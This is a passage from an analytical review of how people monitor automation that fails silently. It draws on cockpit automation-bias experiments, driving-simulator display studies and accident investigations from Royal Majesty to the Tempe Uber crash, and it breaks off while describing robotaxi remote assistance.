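The defence works only when the wrong mode makes the aircraft behave differently soon enough. On some Boeing aircraft, the autothrottle can enter a mode labelled HOLD, in which it stops managing the airspeed. For the first few seconds, the airspeed looks much the same whether or not the autothrottle is managing it. If the aircraft then loses one knot per second and the pilot notices a shortfall of 10 knots, the pilot discovers the problem ten seconds after the label could have revealed it. This delay hardly matters in cruise, but on final approach an airliner descends about 12 feet per second, so it loses about 120 feet of height in that time.

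Under Heymann and Degani's test, the two modes need different indications, which the aircraft's present behaviour doesn't provide. The mode labels distinguish them only for pilots who read and understand the labels. It is hard to attribute the 747 pilots' failures to understand the labels to efficient scanning, because in those cases they had looked at them.

### What helps

ACT ARC attributes monitoring failures in several accidents partly to inadequate airline procedures and poor training. The evidence that more training improves monitoring is mixed.

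Skitka tested several remedies at once on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group received ordinary instructions, which said that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges. A second group was told that they must check them. A third group also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

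The explanation helped students resist wrong instructions. Those who heard it followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary instructions. The order to verify lowered the average only to 3.31, which was not a reliable difference, and the "Verify" prompt had no effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, probably because a silent aid, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people no cue to remember their training. If so, this kind of training is least effective against silent failures, for which operators need it most.

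A second person did not help either. In this experiment the students missed about 31% of the events the aid did not flag. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10%, yet pairs did no better than students working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article, but this looks like the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. The co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, and the students lacked airline crews' practice in working together. Still, Skitka reports that a companion study at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots. That study had no lone pilots for comparison, so it shows that a second pilot does not eliminate the bias but can't show whether one reduces it.

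In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and proposed that both pilots monitoring in parallel may account for some of the monitoring that investigators call inadequate. When both pilots look at the same instrument at once, neither is watching the others, so the second pilot may add less of an independent check. This is a reason to give the monitoring pilot a different scan pattern or different times to look, though an eye-tracking study of this kind can't show that this would catch more faults.

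In the study with the false fire message, Mosier and colleagues tried making pilots answerable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they re-examined the data, however, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so an airline could not necessarily produce the same behaviour by adding a rule.

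Knowledge of the aircraft's systems may help crews handle failures. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities Regarding System Failures*, ten crews faced an unexpected failure in a full flight simulator. Crews that showed better knowledge of the systems, better use of procedures and better teamwork also flew better, and performance suffered badly where these were missing. The study was small and did not randomly assign crews to training, so it cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the crews' general ability. Its results are consistent with the 747 eye-tracking results, in which some pilots saw the mode label but did not understand what it implied. The FAA asks airlines to train pilots to interpret and anticipate modes and to recognise the effects of failed sensors, but concedes that no programme can cover every malfunction.

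Designers can also put mode information where pilots already look. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a display that draws a green border around the speed, altitude or heading reading when a mode change affects it. The 20 participants looked at this display differently from the ordinary one and gave it different ratings for mental demand, and the researchers concluded that it improved awareness. The idea suits pilots who check the mode by watching the aircraft's behaviour, since the reading and the mode appear in the same place. But the study's measures of pupil size and glances are indirect, and they don't show how many more faults pilots would catch, which an operator needs to know.

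### What simulators cannot show

The aid in Skitka's first experiment failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five and a half minutes. Suppose a dangerous silent fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, an invented but not absurd figure. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet one every 125 years on average. No experimenter can reproduce a rate that low. In Parasuraman's experiment, about 20 minutes of steady automation made people miss failures, but nobody has measured the effect of decades of it.

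Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble, because airlines use simulators to practise failures. They are probably more suspicious there than on their fourth flight of the day, which would make simulator results too optimistic and makes the false engine-fire result more worrying. Results from students playing a tracking game for course credit may instead be too pessimistic, because the students have no passengers, no licence to lose and little training, and may care less about a gauge than a pilot would.

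The miss rates therefore cannot be applied to airline flying, since the 40% figure describes only those students and that aid. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, because participants with and without the aid had the same gauges and the same low stakes. They support the claim that an aid can make people overlook a fault they would otherwise have seen. Estimating how often this happens on real flights, and how often another pilot or the aircraft's behaviour exposes the fault in time, would require records of ordinary flights, including those on which nothing went wrong.

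## Driving-simulator experiments with failures that give no warning

When a car misses a hazard and gives no warning, the driver has to notice the hazard, realise that the car won't respond to it, and brake or steer in time. A display could help with any of these steps. It could also change how much the driver trusts the car, and a driver who trusts it more may wait longer before stepping in.

Most experiments on handing control back to a driver involve takeover requests, in which the car signals the driver to take over. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, argue that failures without a request are probably more common in Level 2 cars. They cite two earlier experiments on such failures. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later when the automation failed without warning than when they were driving themselves. Louw and colleagues found that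 drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed, and strayed out of their lane more.

### Showing what the car has detected

Wang, He and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. They put 48 drivers in a simulator with a moving cabin that could overlay information on the view of the road, as an augmented-reality head-up display would. One group of 12 saw no overlay. A second group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line along the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a fourth saw both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

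Each driver was due to meet six silent failures on a city route. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. During a failure, the overlays left out the box around the hazard, drew the planned path through the hazard, or did both, and no alarm sounded. The drivers had some idea of what to expect because each had practised on one silent failure beforehand.

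Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 trials analyzed, or about 85%. The design called for 288 trials, and the paper does not explain why the other 70 are missing. If one display group lost more trials than another, the comparison between displays could be misleading.

After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness and their trust in the car. Awareness ratings averaged 5.2, and the highest was 7. Trust ratings averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91.

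| Display | Awareness compared with no display | Trust compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.6 points higher | No reliable difference |
| Planned path | No reliable difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No reliable difference | 20.8 points higher |

The type of display had no statistically significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers who could see the planned path trusted the car considerably more, but there was no good evidence that they caught more of its failures. They rated their trust just after the car had failed, in some cases after its display had drawn a path straight through a pedestrian.

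Light and visibility mattered much more. Drivers took over less often, and later, at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. The average lead time before the collision was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so an average driver would only just avoid a crash by braking. Lead times were about a second shorter for hidden hazards than for visible ones. If the trials were evenly split between the two, the average for hidden hazards was about 0.6 seconds, and a car braking from 50 km/h would hit the hazard at about 32 km/h.

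The experiment measured whether drivers responded to a failure, not whether they avoided the crash. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond a tenth of its travel, and the response counted as a success if it came within the time window for the hazard. Some of the responses included in the 85% may therefore have come too late to prevent a crash. The paper also gives no count of takeovers outside the time windows, so a display that made drivers take over needlessly could have looked better than it was.

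One reason the boxes might not produce earlier takeovers is that drivers can notice a missing box only if they have already seen the pedestrian it should surround. While the pedestrian is behind the advertising board, a car that is working properly may not draw a box either. The planned path is similarly limited, because a line along an apparently empty road looks normal. In Heymann and Degani's terms, the sound state and the failed state share an indication until the hazard appears, and by then the driver may have only a second left.

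A path display may still help drivers. Wang, He and colleagues cite an experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek in which projecting the path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. The study by Wang, He and colleagues was too small to rule out such a benefit. They estimate that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type.

### The indirect effect through awareness

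Wang, He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation. Their analysis separates the effect a display has on taking over through drivers' awareness from any effect it might have in other ways.

The display of detected objects raised awareness by 0.840 units, and each unit of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.512 units. The indirect effect is the product of these two numbers, about 0.43. On the scale that this kind of analysis normally uses for yes-or-no outcomes, an effect of 0.43 would raise a driver's chance of taking over from 85% to about 93%. The indirect effect was 0.33 for the planned path and 0.21 for the two displays together. All three indirect effects were statistically significant.

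An indirect benefit doesn't guarantee an overall one. For the planned path, the estimated effect of everything else was −0.34, which would cancel the indirect benefit. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero or even positive, but it shows how a display could make drivers feel more aware without changing the number of takeovers.

The link between awareness and takeovers may also exist because taking over raised drivers' awareness ratings. The experimenters controlled which display each driver saw, but not how aware each driver was. Drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so those who had just caught a failure had more reason to feel aware than those who had just missed one. Wang, He and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

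A more basic problem is that their results show lower awareness at night, but in the discussion they describe it as higher and propose a "night-time vigilance effect" on that basis. Drivers also took over less often at night, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that darkness made them more vigilant.

### Feeling aware

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used the same questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), and got an odd result. In the experiment, 18 people at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car or drone that drove or flew itself. About ten seconds into each trial a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second. Participants then reported how many there were, where they were and in what order they had come. They sometimes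 had four camera views, sometimes a vest that vibrated at a point matching each threat's direction, and sometimes both.

Participants reported less awareness and a heavier workload when they supervised the drone than when they supervised the car. This is plausible, since threats could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone and from eight positions at one height around the car. But participants also reported more awareness with only the vest, when the screens were off, than with only the cameras. For the drone, the average awareness scores were 21.5 and 16.0, respectively.

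Part of the explanation is how SART calculates awareness. It adds a person's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation is, so a person can score higher because the task feels easier. Of the 5.5 points the vest added for the drone, about 3.3 came from participants finding the situation less demanding and only about 2 from feeling that they understood it better.

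The vest may have helped, because a vibration in the right place is simpler to interpret than four video feeds. But the paper does not report how often participants located the threats correctly. They had no time limit, and a tone signaled when to pay attention. The vest also took its data from the simulation itself and never missed a threat. These conditions do not resemble a silent failure, in which no tone sounds and the system that drives the vest might itself have missed the hazard.

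Wang, Xing and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which SART was more closely related to operators' confidence than to what they knew. The indirect effect in the driving experiment may therefore partly reflect confidence, which weakens the case for it. A study could settle this by stopping the simulation without notice, asking drivers what is on the road, and comparing their answers with the facts.

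### Trust and the chance to check

Drivers may reject an automated car's sound decision if they cannot see the information it is based on. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) created this situation in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*. Their 28 participants sat in an automated car that overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane rural road. Fog limited the participants' view to 50 metres, but the car had a simulated radar that worked through it. Each participant experienced four overtaking manoeuvres and could cancel any of them by braking.

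Half the participants had a display with a bird's-eye view of the road and its traffic. Half of this group met oncoming cars, which appeared on the display first and then came out of the fog when expected, so these drivers could check the display against what they saw. The rest of this group met no oncoming traffic, so they had nothing to compare the display with.

Drivers who could check the bird's-eye display rejected 18% of the overtaking manoeuvres, compared with an average of 68% in the other three groups. Traffic alone does not explain the difference, because it had no detectable effect on drivers without the display. Drivers who had the display but could not check it trusted the car even less than those without one. Each group had only seven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

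Woide and colleagues recommend that cars show information that drivers can verify, preferably well before a critical manoeuvre. This seems right, since an independent check is a better reason for trust than an attractive screen. However, the automation in this experiment was always correct, so every rejection was unnecessary. The experiment therefore measured only whether checking made drivers more willing to accept good decisions.

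The same experience might make drivers slower to reject a bad decision. A driver in fog can confirm that the radar detected the last few oncoming cars, but cannot check whether it has detected the next one until it is almost too late. If the automated car and the oncoming car are both doing 100 km/h, they close a 50-metre gap in 0.9 seconds. Several successful checks rule out a radar that never detects oncoming traffic, but they are weak evidence against one that occasionally misses a motorcycle.

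### Why studies of uncertainty displays disagree

The controller could also display its uncertainty. A mode icon changes only when the mode does, but an uncertainty display can change continuously, which might prompt a driver to get ready before anything goes wrong. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies with apparently conflicting results. Beller and colleagues used a simple symbol with human features and found that it increased both situation awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars and found that drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner.

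The two results conflict only if higher trust is always the aim. Drivers should trust a car less when it has trouble detecting the road, so the lower trust among Helldin's drivers may mean that the display worked. Trust could also reasonably rise if drivers come to believe that the car will warn them when it has trouble. The form of the display probably matters as well. A symbol with a worried expression suggests what to do, but a driver looking at a bar has to decide how low is too low. Colley and colleagues add that abstract displays may hide the source of the uncertainty, so a driver learns that something is wrong but not where to look.

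Neither approach helps much if the controller is confidently wrong, for example if it mistakes a stationary car for a bridge. Uncertainty displays are therefore most useful for failures that build up gradually, such as when lane markings fade in heavy rain, provided the controller's confidence falls with its accuracy.

### Seeing the hazard and not acting

A driver who notices a hazard may still not respond to it. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues reported three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits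 did not prevent these crashes.

Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to expectation. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act. A camera that checked only where drivers were looking would have classed all 21 as attentive, and better visibility would not have helped them, since they were already looking at the object they hit. Manser, Campbell and colleagues make a related point in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, writing that drivers rely on a mental model of how their vehicle works and make errors when that model is wrong.

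This result deserves more weight than most of the simulator findings because the drivers were in real cars, the automation had worked well for a long time before it failed, and the experimenters recorded whether the drivers crashed. The 85% takeover rate in the Guangzhou simulator looks optimistic by comparison, because those drivers had practised on a failure and then met more of them at short intervals.

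The steering wheel can also give the driver information. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied whether drivers feel that they remain in control of a car and responsible for it. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook traffic on a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They had no pedals, so they could only steer. In each of eight automated trials, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a side collision. The drivers knew the system could make mistakes and that they had to intervene, but received no warning when it failed.

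In half of these trials, the driver and the automation shared the wheel, so each could sense the other's steering. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. Drivers reacted much faster when they shared the wheel, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a somewhat larger margin before a collision. This fits the idea that drivers feel a wrong turn through the wheel sooner than they see it. The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because the researchers detected reactions differently in each arrangement.

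Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. Complacency could explain this result but not the difference between the two arrangements, since sharing the wheel gave drivers both faster reactions and a stronger sense of control. The researchers suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which make them feel more in control.

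Participants also felt that the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs, although it followed a recorded path with fixed settings and did not adapt to anyone. A manufacturer could therefore create the same impression by reducing steering conflict, without improving the car's ability to detect motorcycles.

### What short sessions leave untested

The drivers in the Delft motorcycle experiment experienced eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving. As with pilots in simulators, such frequent failures probably made them more alert than they would be on an ordinary commute. The participants in the four experiments were also young, with an average age between 26 and 30 in each, and many came from universities. Older drivers, or people who have never used driver assistance, may interpret the same display differently.

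A single session can also miss changes in how people respond to a display. Colley and colleagues had 74 people rate displays online over three days while software adjusted the design for some of them in response to their ratings. On the first day, ratings were similar however the designs had been produced. By the end, people whose displays continued to adapt reported more trust, more perceived safety and less mental effort. Nobody in this study had to catch a fault, so it is unclear whether the extra trust would be harmless or dangerous.

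Months of use could have larger effects, good or bad. Drivers might learn which objects their car tends to miss and watch for them. They might instead stop looking at boxes that have been right thousands of times, or get so used to boxes flickering on and off that they no longer notice when one is missing.

The most serious gap concerns failures in which the display looks normal, because Wang, He and colleagues made each failure visible in the overlays, as a missing box or a path through the hazard. A separate problem is that a real car's screen may not match what the controller is computing. Even an accurate display can mislead. If the Ford in San Antonio had detected the stopped Honda and shown its driver the objects it detected, the screen could have displayed a box around the Honda while the cruise control, following its 65 mph rule, held its speed.

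## Accidents in which the display did not reveal the fault

Operators in real accidents did not know that a fault was coming, and some had relied on the same controller for years. These accidents show how long experience affects the way operators check a controller, which a simulator session cannot show. The accidents below differ mainly in why the check failed.

| Why the check failed | Accident | What could have exposed the fault |
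|---|---|---|
| The check used the same data as the controller | *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | A second navigation receiver, buoys, water depth |
| The check used the same data as the controller | Fort Totten, 2009 | The view ahead, a test of the track circuit |
| The screen showed an instruction, not its effect | Cambrian Coast, 2017 | A driver who knew the restrictions |
| The crew did not act on what they could see | Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | Airspeed, a second altimeter |
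| Nothing identified the fault | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A second sensor on the other side of the nose |
| The operator was not watching | Tempe, 2018 | The view through the windscreen |

Several accidents could go in more than one row. The *Royal Majesty*, for example, had an accurate warning on board that nobody read.

### Checks that shared a source

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The satellite receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not include the sideways drift caused by wind and sea. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the autopilot treated them as satellite positions and stopped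 correcting for drift. After about 33 hours, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from its planned track. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using the data would check whether they were valid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had assumed that a receiver that lost its satellites would send blank fields. As a result, the map on the bridge showed the ship on course throughout.

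The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log and gave nearly the same position. The officers had some reason to trust the alarm, because it had usually sounded during earlier, brief losses of the satellite signal, when the map had also jumped about.

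The master also had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the satellite receiver, so the points on the chart matched the map and gave no new information.

The ship's separate Loran-C receiver, which used a network of radio stations on land, gave the correct position when the ship grounded. A drift of 17 miles in 33 hours averages about half a knot. Officers expected the two receivers to agree to within a mile near Bermuda, so at that rate a comparison would have revealed the problem after a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap by then would have been around 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

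The satellite receiver itself showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates from the same small screen every hour, but all testified that they had not seen the letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console. It had chirped for one second when the signal failed, and the installer had never connected it to a louder alarm.

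Near the coast, the officers had other chances to notice the error, but both used the map to interpret evidence that should have made them doubt it. The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. The echo was probably from another buoy, well to the west, but glare on the water prevented him from identifying it by eye. The officer who relieved him took no action when lookouts reported red lights. He then did not find the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the satellite position put the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy." When a lookout later reported blue and white water straight ahead, he again did nothing. The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3.

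On the Washington Metro, the train control system and the people supervising it also depended on the same data. Each stretch of track carried an electrical signal, which a train's wheels interrupted by connecting the two rails. If the signal did not arrive, the system treated the stretch as occupied, so a broken wire would stop trains unnecessarily rather than let them collide. On 22 June 2009, faulty electronics near Fort Totten station generated a signal that resembled the real one. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that the system therefore treated the stretch occupied by train 214 as empty.

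The fault also made train 214 stop there. The system sent speed commands only to stretches of track that it registered as occupied, and a train that received no command showed 0 mph on the operator's console and braked. The operator assumed he was waiting for the train ahead to leave the station, which was reasonable because there was a train at the platform. Behind him, train 112 was running automatically. According to the control system's records, the train's permitted speed dropped to 0 mph for 39 seconds and then returned to 55 mph. It accelerated, and about 48 seconds later it hit train 214. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112. She had pressed the emergency brake, but the stopped train had come into full view too late.

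Both consoles displayed readings that were common in heavy traffic. The control centre's screens were no more reliable, because they coloured each stretch of track according to the same circuits. The centre's software did follow trains from one stretch to the next and could raise an alarm when the tracking failed, a check that works because trains do not disappear. But false indications were familiar, and a sample screen in the NTSB's report shows two stretches near Fort Totten marked as occupied with no train on them. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff had come to regard track-circuit alarms as minor problems that needed no action.

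Maintenance technicians could check a track circuit independently by connecting the rails electrically to imitate a train and seeing whether the circuit reported one. After two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005, the transit authority developed a more thorough version of this test, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed was familiar with it. The circuit at Fort Totten had been failing to detect trains since maintenance work five days before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the more thorough test would have revealed the fault at the time of the work.

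### An instruction shown in place of its effect

The green flags on the signallers' screen at Machynlleth in 2017 also depended on a faulty program, but a second copy of the screen's data would not have fixed the problem. The signallers needed to know what the trains were receiving, and no equipment on their side of the radio link measured that.

The effect was first visible in the driver's cab. *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), an interim report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, says the problem emerged when a driver told the signaller that his display did not reflect the temporary restrictions. According to Modern Railways, these restrictions were long-standing, which probably helped, because regular drivers could know them by heart. A restriction imposed that week might have gone unnoticed for longer. Even so, three trains had already passed without a report,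 so drivers' memories were an unreliable substitute for testing what reached the train.

### Indications that the crew did not act on

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of −8 feet. The autothrottle reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to land (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report. The aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing four crew members and five passengers.

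The pilots had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The mode label read RETARD, which is normal only in the last seconds before touchdown. The airspeed was falling, the nose was rising, and the right altimeter was working. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators criticised the crew for neglecting or dismissing signs that they should abandon the landing.

However, a pilot who never reads the label needs a more noticeable one, while a pilot who reads it and explains it away needs to understand the system better. The crew also had a plausible explanation for the low thrust. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and a crew who must descend quickly expect the engines to be near idle. The fault therefore looked similar to normal operation until the speed dropped below its target, when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

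### A fault that nothing identified

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had less information. On 29 October 2018, their Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that an angle-of-attack sensor was faulty. This sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. It was the only source of data for MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too steep. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

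The pilots could see and feel the nose going down, but no label identified the system responsible. A second angle-of-attack sensor was working on the other side of the aircraft. Boeing had developed an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but it did not work on this aircraft. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* lists activating the alert among the investigators' recommendations. The alert would have directed the crew to the sensors, but because they did not know about MCAS, they would still have had to guess how a bad sensor could move the nose. Boeing later changed MCAS to switch on only if both sensors agree, so the software now compares them instead of the crew.

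Missing information explains the second accident less well. On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had failed just after take-off, according to ENA (2022), the Ethiopian state news agency. By then, pilots had been able to read about MCAS for four months. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, they had instructions for countering it but no formal training.

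Investigators disagreed about the causes of the crash. The Ethiopian report attributed it to MCAS and a lack of documentation for crews. The NTSB called the finding about documentation misleading and argued that a bird had probably broken off the sensor's vane. It also said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The French investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of how the crew performed, especially between the loss of the vane and the moment MCAS activated.

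The French position seems the most useful. A procedure can be hard to apply when several alarms go off at once, and it helps only after the crew have recognised the problem it was written for. But if the crew's handling of the first failure made the second harder to recover from, an investigation that covers only MCAS misses something other crews could learn from.

### An operator who was not watching

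On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Fortune's (2019) report on the NTSB's findings, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then changed the classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

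The safety driver was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that street lights lit the dry road, so the view ahead was her independent source of information. The car did not warn her in time to react. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on an attentive operator to step in.

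This is the clearest case of a human failing to check, but it provides little evidence about what a better display would have done. A screen showing detected objects could have displayed Herzberg for more than five seconds, first as a vehicle and then as something else. The driver would have had to infer from the changing label that the software could not predict her movement. Only a sound or automatic braking would have helped someone looking at a phone. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but the company made this estimate after its engineers knew exactly which crash the software had to prevent.

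### Crews that rejected false readings

Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false values to other systems. These units supply measurements such as airspeed, altitude and attitude. The crew received contradictory warnings at the same time, for stall (flying too slowly) and overspeed (flying too fast). The captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. The crew relied on the steady instruments and landed safely at Learmonth.

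Their cross-check did not protect the passengers, however. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the computers normally filtered out such spikes but could not handle several from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. Although the pilots could choose which display to believe, they could not make the flight computers ignore the faulty unit's data before the first dive.

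The bad readings were also relatively easy to identify because they jumped about and the pilots could compare them with readings from other units in view. The aircraft was high enough to recover. On the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, the false position moved smoothly along the planned track, and the independent receiver was in another room.

The 737 MAX that crashed off Jakarta provides another counterexample, because the crew who flew it the night before faced the same faulty sensor. The captain compared the two main displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. After the nose repeatedly pitched down, the crew, helped by a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim motor through which MCAS acted and flew on to Jakarta. But the KNKT found that the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and that the fault remained unrepaired, so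 the pilots on the next flight did not benefit from what the previous crew had worked out.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators examined that earlier flight only because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. The Turkish Airlines aircraft's flight recorder covered eight flights, and the altimeter had also failed before two earlier landings, both of which ended safely. Counting the accident flights, crews survived these faults on three of the five flights. Nobody would have looked for the three safe flights without the two crashes, so this proportion is not a success rate. The safe flights still show that an accident can make a fault look more unmanageable than it was.

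Accident reports also don't give the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The *Royal Majesty* had been in service for three years, mostly with the satellite receiver selected. If it made one round trip a week, it completed about 150 cruises. An officer who never looked at the Loran-C receiver would have been right about the ship's position on nearly all of them. The NTSB called the officers' reliance on automation excessive, and the grounding supports this, but no one commented on the same habits during the other voyages.

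Knowing the outcome makes the missed clues seem more obvious than they were. Lookouts on a coastal voyage report many lights, and an officer has to decide which ones matter. When fishing boats tried to radio a cruise ship nearly two hours before the grounding, the NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer on watch did not respond, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. The missing buoy and the red lights are harder to excuse, since each warranted a check that would have taken a minute or two.

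Testimony is another source of uncertainty. The chief officer's recollection that the receivers agreed does not fit the ship's drift, and his colleague admitted reporting a buoy he had not seen. Recorders help to correct such accounts. On the *Royal Majesty*, an automatic log at the back of the bridge had printed impossible courses, alternating between 197° and 0°, ever since the satellite signal failed. Investigators used the log to date the failure to the minute, but nobody had used it or the other accurate indications during the voyage.

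Operating records can fill part of the gap because they cover uneventful days as well as accidents. The Washington Metro's control system collected data from its equipment every second and archived the changes. After near-collisions in 2005 drew attention to a faulty track circuit, the NTSB used this archive to find that the circuit had been malfunctioning since at least 1988, the earliest year with data. A search for stretches of track where trains seemed to disappear could have found such circuits before a crash, and the transit authority had software for this kind of analysis.

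Confidential reporting schemes, such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, collect accounts from pilots who caught a problem in time. These accounts describe successful checks, which accident reports omit. But pilots choose whether to file them, so the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs, and faults that nobody noticed are not reported.

Investigators have calculated rates for a few faults. The ATSB knew of three cases of the data-unit failure that occurred on Qantas 72, in more than 128 million hours of operation. Only one had led to a pitch-down command, in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. At that rate, a pilot flying 800 hours a year would expect to experience such a dive once in 35,000 years. These figures cover equipment failures, and nobody has a comparable count of how often crews faced a misleading display and worked out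 that it was wrong.

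## Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems in service

Robotaxi companies can log every question a car sends to a human, the answer, and what the car did next, which are records that accident investigators lack. The companies publish very little of this, so the public evidence on remote assistance comes mainly from a few incidents and from letters that companies wrote to a US senator.

### How remote assistance works

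SAE International's definition, which Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, quote, calls remote assistance "event-driven", meaning that it starts when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The ADS cannot classify an object, or is unsure whether a manoeuvre is allowed, and the vehicle slows or stops.
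2. The vehicle sends camera images and a question over the mobile network.
3. An assistant looks at the images on a screen and answers the question, approves a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed, or suggests a path.
4. The ADS checks the answer against its own data and either uses or rejects it.
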